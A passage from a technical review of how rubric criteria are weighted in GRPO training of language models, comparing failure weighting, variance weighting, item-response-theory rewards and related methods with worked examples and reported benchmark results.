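| Responses | Criteria met | Equal weights: reward | Equal weights: advantage | Failure weights: reward | Failure weights: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 1, 2 | 0.50 | +0.38 | 0.12 | −0.20 |
| One | 1, 3 | 0.50 | +0.38 | 0.41 | +2.48 |
| One | 1 | 0.25 | −2.65 | 0 | −1.27 |

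With equal weights, the only response that meets the difficult criterion gets the same advantage as the six ordinary ones, and most of the update serves to make the worst response less likely. Failure weights give the rare success a clearly higher advantage than the others. They also put the six ordinary responses just below the average, so the update makes them slightly less likely, even though they meet criterion 2 and the favored response doesn't.

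Weights that change during training also make the average reward a poor measure of progress. Suppose 90% of responses meet one criterion, 50% meet another, and each criterion's weight is its failure rate. The average reward is then (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5)/0.6, or 0.57. If the policy improves until every response meets the first criterion, that criterion's weight drops to zero and the average reward falls to 0.50. GRPO isn't affected, because it only compares responses within a group, but developers need a second score with fixed weights to track the policy's progress.

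### How a weight changes the update

An appendix to *CompoWorld* works out what the weights do inside GRPO. Write $W$ for the sum of the weights. The group's average reward is then $\sum_j w_j p_j / W$. Subtracting it from a response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ gives the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{\sigma W}\sum_j w_j\,(b_{ij} - p_j)$$

Now let $z_i$ be the change in the policy's parameters that would most directly make response $i$ more likely (the gradient of its log-probability, averaged over its tokens). At the start of an update, GRPO moves the parameters along the average of $A_i z_i$. Grouping the terms by criterion instead of by response gives

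$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_i z_i = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_j \frac{w_j}{W}\,g_j, \qquad g_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (b_{ij} - p_j)\,z_i$$

where $N$ is the number of responses. Each $g_j$ is the part of the update that belongs to criterion $j$. It favors responses that meet the criterion over responses that don't, and the criterion's share of the total weight multiplies it. In the example, equal weights multiply every part by 0.25. Failure weights multiply the part for criterion 3 by 0.41 and the part for criterion 2 by 0.12, a ratio of 3.5 to 1.

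The parts also differ in size before any weighting. The standard deviation of the verdicts, $\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$, gives a rough measure of this size and is 0.43 for criterion 2 and 0.33 for criterion 3. Including it reduces the ratio from 3.5 to about 2.7. Under the weighting rule, a criterion's influence is the product of its failure frequency and this standard deviation, which peaks at a pass rate of one quarter instead of the one half found with equal weights. The rule therefore gives the most influence to criteria that the policy meets occasionally, and little to those it almost never meets. This estimate assumes that the directions $z_i$ are unrelated to one another, and the equation itself holds only at the start of an update, before GRPO's limits on each step take effect.

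In the experiments, the model trained with failure weights started at about 0.63 on a separate set of evaluation tasks, and the one trained without them started at about 0.68. The model with failure weights moved ahead around step 50, and by step 140 it scored 0.76, compared with 0.67 for the other. If both runs began from the same model, their starting scores should have been about equal, so the initial gap suggests that the measure is noisy or differed slightly between the runs.

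The rule's practical contribution was modest. The complete system scored an average of 9.2 points higher than its starting model across eight benchmarks, but only 1.2 of those points came from reinforcement learning. The rest came from imitating 3,000 successful examples. Reinforcement learning slightly lowered the score on a test of banking support.

### Focal Reward

*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies failure weighting to open-ended text. It starts with equal weights or weights written by GPT-4o, then multiplies each by the remaining room for improvement on its criterion. The name comes from focal loss, an image-recognition method that emphasizes neglected categories.

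Their grader compares the eight responses in pairs and scores each response from 0 to 10 on every criterion. A response gains 1 or 2 points for each comparison it wins, depending on the margin, and loses as many for each defeat, so its reward lies between −14 and +14. The system then estimates how saturated each criterion is. This estimate, $P_k$, is the average score on criterion $k$ divided by 10, with better responses counting for more. A response with reward $R$ counts in proportion to $e^{R/10}$, so one that won every comparison clearly counts about 16 times as much as one that lost them all. The new weight is

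$$w_k' \propto w_k\,(1 - P_k + \epsilon)^{\gamma}$$

where $w_k$ is the starting weight, $\epsilon$ is a small constant and $\gamma$, set to 2, controls the strength of the effect. After rescaling the weights to their original total, the system recalculates the outcome of every comparison. It doesn't need any new verdicts.

Squaring makes the weights differ much more between criteria than they do under CompoWorld's rule. A criterion with half of its range left gets 25 times the weight of one with a tenth left, compared with about 5 times under CompoWorld's. In the eight-response example, using plain pass rates for $P_k$, the shares would be 0, 0.03, 0.42 and 0.55.

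Huang, Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen models on general and science prompts from *OpenRubrics*, 10,000 of each. These are averages over six benchmarks:

| Aggregation | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Veto | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Emphasis on the lowest-scoring criterion | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Equal weights, fixed | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
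| GPT-4o's weights, fixed | 43.3 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| Focal Reward from equal weights | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |
| Focal Reward from GPT-4o's weights | 45.3 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

Focal Reward's reported average gain over the best fixed method was 1.38 to 2.50 points, using whichever version of Focal Reward did better on each model. The method beat every fixed alternative in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark when it started from GPT-4o's weights, and in 17 when it started from equal weights. On the largest model, the gains were uneven, with Arena-Hard rising by 8.5 points and the other five benchmarks by an average of 1.3.

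This table also provides the closest thing to a direct comparison between weighting by importance and weighting by failure. Replacing equal weights with GPT-4o's changed the averages by −0.2, +0.6 and +0.9 points, while applying Focal Reward to equal weights raised them by 2.2, 2.0 and 2.4. However, GPT-4o wrote its weights directly as numbers, a method Yang and colleagues found hardly better than equal weighting, so a better measure of importance might have narrowed the gap.

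Weighting can focus too much on a model's weaknesses. Emphasizing only the lowest-scoring criterion did 2.9 to 4.2 points worse than equal weights on every model.

### Results on hard criteria

Huang, Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the policies improved on the criteria that carried extra weight. They called a criterion from the training prompts hard if the untrained model averaged below 5 out of 10 on it, and easy if it averaged above 8.5. A response passed a criterion if its score exceeded the threshold for that group.

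| Prompts and model | Hard criteria passed, fixed weights | Hard criteria passed, Focal Reward | Easy criteria passed, fixed weights | Easy criteria passed, Focal Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2% | 47.4% | 88.6% | 88.2% |
| General, Qwen3-8B | 35.9% | 42.6% | 87.9% | 87.6% |
| General, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 29.4% | 34.5% | 88.1% | 87.8% |
| Science, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.0% | 49.4% | 89.3% | 90.1% |
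| Science, Qwen3-8B | 41.6% | 49.2% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| Science, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 38.4% | 47.5% | 88.7% | 89.2% |

The pass rate on hard criteria rose by 5 to 10 points in every case. The average score over all criteria rose by at most 0.04 out of 10, because few criteria are hard.

One prompt asks the model to play a character in the first person. With fixed weights, a fluent and detailed response ranked high even though it didn't speak as the character. Focal Reward gave the neglected requirement more weight and ranked a response that followed it higher. Such reversals were uncommon, as about 70% of comparison results didn't change and another 20% kept the same winner but by a clear margin instead of a narrow one.

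Responses were also 17% to 32% shorter than with fixed weights, though still more than twice as long as before training. The shorter responses cut training steps on the smallest model from 282 to 175 seconds, while the reweighting added 0.04 seconds.

### Old counts and weak responses

Two further experiments with the 7-billion-parameter model tested when and over which responses to count failures. The scores are averages over the four general benchmarks:

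| Weights | Average |
|---|---|
| Equal, fixed | 46.1 |
| Focal weights calculated at the start, then frozen | 46.0 |
| Updated, with all responses counting the same | 46.7 |
| Updated, with better responses counting more | 48.6 |

Weights based on the model's failures at the start of training were no better than equal weights. This is direct evidence against counting failures only once, but it comes from one model, and the failures were counted in that model's own early responses. Counts from several stronger models might stay useful for longer.

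Updating the criterion weights helped much less when every response in the group counted equally, possibly because weak responses fail many criteria the policy can already meet on a good attempt. Their failures would then be weak evidence of what it still has to learn. CompoWorld's rule counts every response equally, so this result suggests it could improve by counting better responses more heavily.

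Huang, Zhao and colleagues also argue mathematically that the best weights are proportional to $w_k H_k^{\gamma_0}$, where $H_k$ is the room for improvement on criterion $k$ and $\gamma_0$ is a positive constant. But the proof assumes that the useful training signal from each criterion is proportional to that same expression. It shows that the weights should be proportional to the signal, but not that the signal grows with the room for improvement, so the experiments are better support for the rule.

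### MetaRubric's bounded adjustments

Fan and Yoon let failures change the weights far less. They give nice-to-have criteria a base weight of 4, should-have criteria 5, must-have criteria 6, and contraindications (things a response must avoid) 8.

One criterion of one prompt supplies too few failures for a reliable estimate, so they pool criteria from many prompts. Their training data pair each prompt with a copy in which one relevant fact is different, such as the patient's age, and a label records how each criterion changes between the two. Criteria with the same class and the same label form a group. At the end of each training stage, a separate grading pass over at most 96 responses finds the failure rate $L_g$ of each group, and the weights change as follows:

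$$w_k = \omega_h\,e^{\tau_g}, \qquad \tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + \eta\,(L_g - \bar{L})$$

Here $\omega_h$ is the base weight of class $h$, $\bar{L}$ is the average failure rate across groups, and $\tau_g$ is the adjustment for group $g$, which starts at zero. The step size $\eta$ is 0.1, so a group whose failure rate is 30 percentage points above average gains about 3% in weight per stage.

The adjustment can't exceed $\log(6/5)$ in either direction, so a weight can rise by at most 20% or fall by at most a sixth. A nice-to-have criterion can rise to 4.8 at most and a must-have criterion can fall to 5 at most, so no single nice-to-have criterion can outweigh a must-have one. It could still outweigh a should-have criterion, which can fall to 4.17, so an additional rule keeps the classes in order among criteria with the same label. Several nice-to-have criteria together can still outweigh a must-have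 one.

If each criterion in the eight-response example were its own group, and all the groups were in the same class, the shares after one stage would be 0.24, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.26. If the failure rates never changed, the shares would settle at about 0.20, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.30.

### What the adjustments contributed

On PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, Fan and Yoon's complete method scored 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points higher than GRPO with a fixed rubric, depending on the model. It had the best result of five training methods in 19 of 21 comparisons. But besides weighting criteria, the method rewrites them, trains on the altered prompts, and checks that a response contains what the grader credits, so these gains don't isolate the effect of the weighting.

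Other results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen models come closer. The first column shows accuracy on difficult health conversations, and the second shows scores on questions about dental X-rays:

| Training | HealthBench Hard | MMOral-OPG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| GRPO, fixed rubric | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm | 13.28 | 25.72 |
| MetaRubric | 13.02 | 26.35 |
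| MetaRubric, wording and weights frozen | 9.85 | 21.95 |
| New run with MetaRubric's final rubric | 9.04 | 21.78 |

Freezing both the wording and the weights of the criteria lowered the scores by 3.17 and 4.40 points. When Fan and Yoon froze only one of them, the wording mattered more for the health conversations and the weights more for the X-rays. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences are hard to interpret. Switching the training algorithm to Dr. GRPO raised the scores about as much as all of MetaRubric did.

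The new run tests whether the adapted rubric is useful on its own. The run recovered only 5.0% and 20.7% of MetaRubric's gains over the untrained model, and did worse than plain GRPO with the original rubric. Fan and Yoon conclude that the sequence of changes matters, since a rubric fitted to the errors of a nearly finished policy may not suit a new one. Focal Reward's frozen weights also failed, which is consistent with this explanation. But MetaRubric's weights can differ from their base values by only a fifth, which seems too little to undo most of the benefit of training. The revised wording is a more likely cause, because 45% of the HealthBench criteria and 61% of those for dental X-rays changed in wording or label at least once. Chance may also have contributed, since there was only one run of each.

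### When a frequent failure deserves no extra weight

A policy may frequently fail a criterion because the criterion itself is bad. If a rubric requires a detail that a sensible answer would leave out, good responses will fail the criterion, and failure weighting will train the policy to add the detail. Two conflicting criteria, such as a tight word limit and a long list of required points, could also alternate in gaining weight, as progress on one causes failures on the other.

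Zhang, Xu and colleagues try to find out why the policy fails a criterion before they decide how to respond. They sample one set of responses from the prompt alone and another with the rubric added to the prompt. If the policy meets a criterion only when the rubric is in the prompt, the criterion is within its abilities, and they train the policy to meet it without the rubric. If no response in either set meets the criterion, they have a model rewrite it so that partial progress counts, but they never change its weight. The complete method averaged 61.9 with Qwen3-4B and 66.4 with Qwen3-8B over seven benchmarks, compared with 59.4 and 64.0 for training with fixed rubrics. The diagnosis can show that a criterion is too hard but not whether it is worth meeting, so someone still has to read the criteria that the policy fails most often.

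Grader errors also distort the count. If all eight responses in a group meet a criterion but the grader wrongly rejects two, the failure frequency is 0.25 instead of 0, and all of the added weight goes to a difference that doesn't exist. A grader can also credit missing content, as Fan and Yoon found in a deletion test. The criterion then looks mastered and loses weight while the policy still needs to learn it. CompoWorld largely avoids both problems because programs do the checking. Huang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can amplify a biased grader's errors. Fan and Yoon count failures in a separate grading pass, so the training grader's verdicts don't set the weights directly, but their published configuration uses the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, for both.

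A frequent failure can also be trivial. This matters less for CompoWorld's tasks, where the agent has to meet every criterion anyway, but an answer to a health question can omit a minor point and still be good. Suppose that 90% of responses to the chest-pain prompt tell the son to call an ambulance (5 points), 80% list the symptoms to report (3 points), and 20% advise keeping the father seated (2 points). Focal Reward's formula, with these pass rates as $P_k$, gives the following weights:

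| Criterion | Original share | Calculation | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: call an ambulance | 0.50 | 5 × 0.1² = 0.05 | 0.03 |
| B: list the symptoms | 0.30 | 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 | 0.08 |
| C: keep him seated | 0.20 | 2 × 0.8² = 1.28 | 0.88 |

A response that left out only the ambulance would score 0.97, while one that left out only the advice about sitting would score 0.12.

In Huang, Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the two sets of starting weights produced very similar final weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 across levels of remaining room. They present this as robustness to the choice of starting weights. It also means the method overrides most of the importance judgments in the starting weights. That may have done little harm with GPT-4o's weights, which weren't much better than equal ones, but it would matter if physicians had set them. A smaller exponent would preserve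 more of the original order, and MetaRubric's bounds preserve nearly all of it.

### Whether mastered criteria slip

Once a criterion has lost most of its weight, training does little to keep the policy meeting it. Weighting rules that recount failures during training partly correct this. In the eight-response example, suppose one response stops meeting criterion 1. Under pure failure weighting, the criterion's share rises from 0 to 0.06, so that response loses 0.06 of the reward, compared with 0.25 under equal weights. If half of the responses failed criterion 1, its share would be 0.19. The penalty grows only as failures spread, so a policy could settle at a low but steady failure rate. The square in Focal Reward weakens the correction further, so a single failure would give criterion 1 less than 1% of the weight.

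Compared with fixed weights, Focal Reward lowered the pass rate on easy criteria by only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points on general prompts, and raised it by 0.5 to 0.8 points on science prompts. These figures are averages over many criteria, so the pass rate on a few of them could still have fallen sharply.

Rare failures matter more on some criteria than on others. Occasionally leaving out a friendly closing does no harm, but occasionally failing to mention an ambulance when one is needed might. A developer could give a criterion of the second kind a fixed share of the reward, or let failure on it veto the reward, and use failure counts to weight only the other criteria.

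## Criteria that every sampled answer passes or fails, 2026

In the four-criterion example of the previous section, all eight responses met criterion 1, six met criterion 2, one met criterion 3 and none met criterion 4. Failure weighting gave criterion 4 nearly half the total weight, but it had no effect on the update. Criteria like 1 and 4 are very common, and several papers from 2026 propose ways to handle them.

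### Why the weight makes no difference

In the previous section's formula for the advantage, criterion $j$ contributes its weight times $(b_{ij} - p_j)$, the verdict on response $i$ minus the pass rate. The verdict and the pass rate are both 1 if every response meets the criterion and both 0 if none does, so in either case the criterion contributes nothing, whatever its weight.

If the four criteria are worth one point each, seven responses score 2 points and one scores 1. Raising criterion 1 to 100 points changes the totals to 101 and 100, so the gap is still one point. Dividing by the points available makes the gap smaller, but GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which has shrunk in the same proportion, so the advantages stay at +0.38 for the seven responses and −2.65 for the other one. In GRPO variants that skip the second division, the extra weight would weaken the whole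 update for this prompt but still couldn't change the ranking of the responses.

In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often sampled responses all pass or all fail a criterion. They sampled groups of responses from two untrained policies on 1,300 prompts, some from HealthBench and some about images. Between 17% and 26% of criteria were *saturated*, meaning that every response in the group met them, and between 20% and 33% were *unmet*, meaning that none did. Together, saturated and unmet criteria held 45% to 51% of the weight within their categories and included about half of the criteria that people had weighted most heavily.

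Criteria that every sampled answer passes or fails remain common during training. *RuACT* (2026) reports 122,768 observations of single criteria from a medical training run with Qwen3-4B. Of these, 35.7% were saturated (every answer passed) and 25.2% were unmet (every answer failed). The combined share stayed close to 60% at every checkpoint shown.

Eight responses are a small sample, so some criteria go unmet by chance. A criterion that the policy meets 10% of the time has a 43% chance of going unmet in a group of eight. But sampling more responses is an inefficient way to find the missing successes. *RuACT* drew 64 new responses per prompt from the untrained model, and only 21% of the initially unmet criteria were met in any of them.

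### Weighting by variance

If only differences within the group matter, it is natural to weight each criterion by how much the responses differ on it. *Check Your Work* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) does this with discriminative variance weighting (DIVA). A model writes a checklist for the prompt, and the items that best separate the current responses get the most weight. The paper reports an 11.8% improvement in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 with Qwen3-8B.

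Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, restate the rule for yes-or-no verdicts:

$$R_i = \frac{\sum_j (v_j + \epsilon)\,b_{ij}}{\sum_j (v_j + \epsilon)}, \qquad v_j = p_j(1 - p_j)$$

Here $v_j$ is the variance of the verdicts on criterion $j$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The variance is zero when all responses pass or all fail, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half pass.

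In the eight-response example the variances are 0, 0.19, 0.11 and 0, so the four criteria get shares of 0, 0.63, 0.37 and 0. Failure weighting gave criterion 3 more than three times the weight of criterion 2. Variance weighting reverses their order, which changes what the policy learns:

| Responses | Criteria met | Advantage, equal weights | Advantage, failure weights | Advantage, variance weights |
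|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 1, 2 | +0.38 | −0.20 | +0.52 |
| One | 1, 3 | +0.38 | +2.48 | −0.71 |
| One | 1 | −2.65 | −1.27 | −2.42 |

The only response that meets criterion 3 is the one that failure weights reinforce most strongly. Variance weights make it less likely.

### When failure frequency and variance agree

The variance of a criterion equals its failure frequency multiplied by its pass rate. Take two criteria with pass rates $p$ and $q$, where $p$ is lower. Failure weighting always favors the one with pass rate $p$. The difference between their variances is

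$$p(1-p) - q(1-q) = (q - p)(p + q - 1)$$

so variance weighting favors it only if the two pass rates add up to more than 1. In the example they add up to 0.125 + 0.75 = 0.875, and the two rules disagree. If three responses had met criterion 3 instead of one, the sum would be 1.125, and both rules would favor it. They should therefore agree more often late in training, when the policy meets most criteria more than half the time, and disagree most over things it rarely does.

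GRPO already takes variance into account. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), a study of how training algorithms weight successes and failures, shows that for a single 0-or-1 reward, subtracting the group's average scales the update by $p(1-p)$. The same algebra works for one criterion of a rubric. The part of the update that belongs to criterion $j$, which the previous section called $g_j$, can be written as

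$$g_j = p_j(1-p_j)\,(\bar{z}_{\text{met}} - \bar{z}_{\text{unmet}})$$

where the two averages are the directions that would make responses more likely, taken over those that meet the criterion and those that don't. Variance weighting multiplies this by $p_j(1-p_j)$ again. Before any weighting, a criterion that half of the responses meet has a factor 2.3 times as large as one that a single response in eight meets. With variance weights the ratio becomes 5.2.

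There is some reason to favor the more common success, because a single pass in eight may be a grading error. But variance is also sensitive to grading errors. In the previous section's example, a grader wrongly rejects two of eight good responses. This raises the variance weight from 0 to 0.19, three-quarters of its maximum, while the failure weight rises to only a quarter of its maximum. A criterion so vague that the grader decides it by chance would have the highest variance.

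### POW3R keeps the importance weights

DIVA's formula takes no account of which criteria matter most to the user. Tyagi and colleagues wanted to keep that information, so their method, POW3R, multiplies each human-assigned weight by a factor that depends on disagreement:

$$\hat{\alpha}_j = \text{clip}\left(1 - \lambda + \lambda\,\frac{g_j}{\bar{g}}\right), \qquad g_j = \sqrt{v_j + \epsilon}$$

Here $g_j$ is roughly the standard deviation of the verdicts on the criterion (not the $g_j$ defined above), and $\bar{g}$ is the weighted average of these values over the criterion's category, such as visual reasoning or truthfulness. The setting $\lambda$ controls how far the factor can move from 1, and the clip keeps it between fixed limits. Each category's share of the reward stays the same, so a category doesn't lose influence when the policy masters it.

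The factors change gradually, once per pass through the training data, so they reflect an earlier group of responses to the prompt, not the group that the grader is scoring. The lower limit matters because if a factor could fall to zero, the first response to meet a previously unmet criterion would receive no reward for it.

The chest-pain rubric, still with pass rates of 90%, 80% and 20%, shows how differently the rules treat importance. For POW3R, we assume that all three criteria belong to one category, $\lambda = 1/2$, and the factors have fully adjusted without reaching their limits.

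| Criterion | Original share | Focal Reward | DIVA | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: call an ambulance | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| B: list the symptoms | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| C: keep him seated | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.21 |

POW3R barely changes the weights here, because all three criteria still separate some responses. It has more effect on rubrics with many criteria that every response passes or every response fails. When Tyagi and colleagues replayed their sampled groups, the share of weight on such criteria fell by 8 percentage points for the image tasks and 12 for HealthBench, and the spread of rewards within a group grew by 25% to 37%.

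They then trained three policies on each of the two datasets, averaging three runs per setting. POW3R won 24 of 30 comparisons against an all-or-nothing reward, a fixed weighted sum, and fixed weights balanced by category. It also reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. One model graded during training and a stronger one from the same family graded the final tests, so the training and test grades are not fully independent.

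### Treating criteria as exam questions

Two responses can meet the same number of criteria and still differ in quality, if one of them met harder criteria. Item response theory, a branch of educational testing, handles the same problem for exams. It describes each question by its *difficulty* and by its *discrimination*, which is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. Yazdani and colleagues treat each response as a student and each criterion as a question:

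$$P(b_{ij} = 1) = \Phi\big(a_j(z_i - d_j)\big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the quality of the response, $d_j$ is the criterion's difficulty, $a_j$ is its discrimination, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response whose quality equals a criterion's difficulty has a 50% chance of meeting it.

At each training step:

1. The policy writes eight responses, and a grader checks every criterion.
2. A small network reads the prompt and each criterion and predicts its difficulty and discrimination.
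3. For each response, the program finds the quality that best explains its whole pattern of verdicts, starting from the assumption that quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0.
4. That quality becomes the reward in GRPO, and the new verdicts also update the network.

If two criteria have difficulties of 0 and 2 and each has a discrimination of 1, a response that meets only the easy one gets a reward of 0.43, and a response that meets only the hard one gets 0.61. A simple count of criteria met would give both responses the same reward.

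Because this reward isn't a sum, a criterion that all responses pass or all fail can still change the gaps between their rewards. If both responses also fail a third criterion of difficulty 1, the gap widens from 0.19 to 0.22. In a larger group, such changes can affect the relative sizes of the advantages. Two responses with identical verdicts still get equal rewards, though, so a criterion that no response meets gives the policy no example to learn from.

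In the model, every verdict depends on one underlying quality, and better responses are more likely to meet each criterion. This assumption is doubtful for a rubric that includes both brevity and completeness. The reward also leaves out the importance points, so a safety criterion gets no extra weight for being about safety.

### The methods compared

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with each reward on medical questions, two sets of science questions and a smaller mixed set. The scores are percentages of the available rubric points:

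| Reward | Science questions from RubricHub | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 70.9 | 70.0 |
| Fixed points | 77.8 | 73.8 |
| DIVA | 78.3 | 73.1 |
| POW3R | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| Item response model | 79.4 | 75.5 |

DIVA did worse on average than fixed weights. This may be partly because the measure counts importance points, which DIVA ignores. POW3R, which keeps them, scored 0.9 points higher than fixed weights. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

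The item response model's advantage seems to come from the predicted difficulties. When the researchers estimated difficulty from pass rates instead, the averages were 73.8 and 73.9, no better than fixed points. A pass rate from eight responses is noisy, and the wording of a criterion helps indicate how hard it is.

The result also depends on the model being trained. On the share of criteria met, the method scored 0.2 points below fixed point values with Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 above them with Llama-3.1-8B. With Qwen3.5-4B, the gains were largest in the difficulty bands that failure weighting also targets. Scores rose by 2.8 to 5.6 points in seven of the eight bands, including all the harder ones.

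A more dependable benefit may be that less grading is needed. The model can estimate which unchecked criterion would be most informative about the current responses and have the grader check that one next. When the grader checked half of the criteria, chosen this way, the average score stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary training with full grading, and each training step took 24% to 29% less time on the medical and science questions.

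### Showing the policy what it missed

Reweighting can't help with a criterion that no response meets, but adding the criterion to the prompt can. *RuACT* took 100 unmet criteria and added each to the prompt of the untrained policy. The share of responses meeting them rose from 1.1% to 91.3%, compared with 3.4% when the prompt contained only general advice. So the policy was nearly always able to meet these criteria but rarely did so unprompted. Some of the increase overstates the policy's ability, because a criterion that names the correct diagnosis gives the answer away.

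RuscaRL, one of the baselines in *RuACT*, puts rubric criteria in the prompt while the policy samples its training responses. If the criteria lead at least one of the eight responses to meet criterion 4, the group now contains a success to reinforce. But users won't supply a rubric, so the policy also has to learn to meet the criteria without one.

*RuACT* lets the policy teach itself instead:

1. It picks up to three unmet criteria with the largest weights and adds them to the prompt.
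2. A frozen copy of the current policy writes one response to this expanded prompt. Teaching goes ahead only if that response earns a higher total reward than all eight ordinary ones.
3. The program takes the best ordinary response and, at each token, compares what the frozen copy would write next with the criteria in view and what the policy would write without them.
4. Training moves the second set of probabilities toward the first, alongside the usual GRPO update.

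The condition in step 2 guards against responses that meet the missing criterion but neglect others. The policy learns how its own best attempt would have continued if it had known what to include, and never copies the guided response directly.

The researchers tracked 931 initially unmet criteria through training. After 200 steps, the policy met 42.9% of them in at least one of eight unguided responses, compared with 35.0% under ordinary GRPO. The 35.0% is surprisingly high, since a criterion that every sampled answer fails contributes nothing to the update. Presumably, learning to meet other criteria also helped with many of these, or a response met one by chance and training could then reinforce it.

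### Splitting criteria that everyone meets

Another demonstration is no use for a saturated criterion, since every response already meets it. The responses may still differ in how well they meet it, and a separate grader asked to score this found differences in 71% of cases.

*RuACT* therefore has a model propose finer child criteria, based on the question and the original criterion. It keeps up to three on which the eight responses disagree. The children share half of the original weight:

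$$R'_{ij} = \frac{w_j}{W}\left[\frac{1}{2}\,b_{ij} + \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} c_{ijk}\right]$$

Here $W$ is the total positive weight of the rubric, $m$ is the number of children, and $c_{ijk}$ is 1 if response $i$ meets child $k$. For example, criterion A in the chest-pain rubric is worth 5 points. Once every response mentions an ambulance, the criterion might get two children, one requiring the advice to come in the first sentence and the other requiring the emergency number. The original criterion would then be worth 2.5 points and each child 1.25. A policy that stops meeting the original criterion would therefore still lose points, which it wouldn't under RARE.

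Adding the child criteria modestly increased how often the reward ordered responses as an independent judge did, from 57.7% to 60.8% of cases. Agreement fell to 53.6% when the researchers shuffled the verdicts on those criteria, so the improvement doesn't come merely from breaking ties.

These are averages over two medical and two science benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
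| None | 41.2 | 52.8 |
| GRPO, fixed weights | 45.0 | 56.5 |
| Reweighting modeled on POW3R | 45.3 | 57.3 |
| RuscaRL | 45.8 | 56.8 |
| *RuACT*, teaching only | 46.3 | 57.6 |
| *RuACT*, finer criteria only | 47.0 | 57.3 |
| *RuACT*, both | 47.2 | 59.1 |

Reweighting again improved scores by less than a point over fixed weights. The complete method improved them by more than 2 points, but the gains were uneven. On Qwen3-4B, it added 4.6 points on ResearchQA, a test of research questions, but only 0.5 on the science questions most like those in training. RuscaRL scored lower than plain GRPO on HealthBench with both models.

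### Introducing criteria one at a time

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) starts training with a single criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half of the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. With five criteria, the newest has a weight of 0.5 and the other four have 0.125 each.

The method was designed mainly to stop the policy from overfitting to a fixed rubric, but its grading also handles criteria that no response meets. A frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair of responses on each active criterion, and a response's reward is its share of wins. Eight stories might all fail a yes-or-no test of whether the ending surprises the reader, yet one ending will usually be more surprising than another. The signal comes from these comparisons rather than from the schedule, since with yes-or-no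 verdicts, giving a new criterion half of the weight would achieve nothing until some response met it.

The method uses no stronger model during training. It relies on the policy being better at choosing between two stories than at writing one. The researchers checked this by having Qwen3-4B pick the best of several of its own stories. The chosen stories won more than half of their comparisons against ordinary ones, and their win rate rose when the model had more stories to choose from.

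In human evaluations, the trained model's stories beat the starting model's 70.5% of the time. On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares stories, its win rate was 73.9%, against 57.5% for a model trained with a fixed rubric and absolute scores. The two models scored almost the same on another writing benchmark (80.9 and 80.3). The trained model kept improving past 1,000 steps, while the fixed-rubric model leveled off within a few hundred. The two models differed in both schedule and grading method, so these comparisons don't show how much each contributed.

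### When a confident grader outweighs the rubric

So far the verdicts have mostly been yes or no. Some graders instead return a continuous score, such as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", which breaks many ties. But this score also depends on the grader's confidence, which may be much higher for some criteria than for others.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's *reward gain* as the average score of responses that truly meet it minus the average score of those that don't. Criteria with equal weights but different gains have unequal influence.

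Suppose the grader gives +10 or −10 for a heading, which is easy to check, but only +2 or −2 each for a suitable tone and a clear argument. Response X has the tone and the argument but no heading, and Response Y has only the heading. X meets two of the three criteria but ranks below Y, because its average score is (2 + 2 − 10)/3 = −2 and Y's is (10 − 2 − 2)/3 = +2.

Fan and colleagues divide the difference between two responses' rewards into a part that depends on the number of criteria met, a part due to unequal gains, and leftover noise. In the example, which has no noise, the first part favors X by 3.1 and the second favors Y by 7.1, so Y's reward is higher by 4. Unequal gains can also help, if the better response meets the criteria with larger gains. With Mistral-7B as the grader and all criteria treated as equally important, the response that met more criteria got the higher reward in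 99.0% of pairs when the gains favored it and in 86.4% when they favored the other response.

Rescaling the scores so that every criterion had the same gain made the rankings less accurate, even when the gains were calculated from correct labels. The share of response groups ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. One reason is that criteria with small gains are hard for the grader to judge, and stretching their scores also stretches the errors. Converting the scores to yes-or-no verdicts reduced the share on the first dataset to 31.4%, partly because so many responses tied.

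Fan and colleagues instead limit extreme scores. They estimate a typical low score and a typical high score from the current response group, then move any score outside that range to the nearer limit. If the limits were −3 and +3 in the example, the heading would count for 3 instead of 10, and X would win, averaging +0.33 to Y's −0.33. Scores within the limits don't change, so the reward keeps most of the information in the continuous scores. Of the methods compared, this one ranked responses best on every measure and, as a reward for GRPO, produced the highest WritingBench score.

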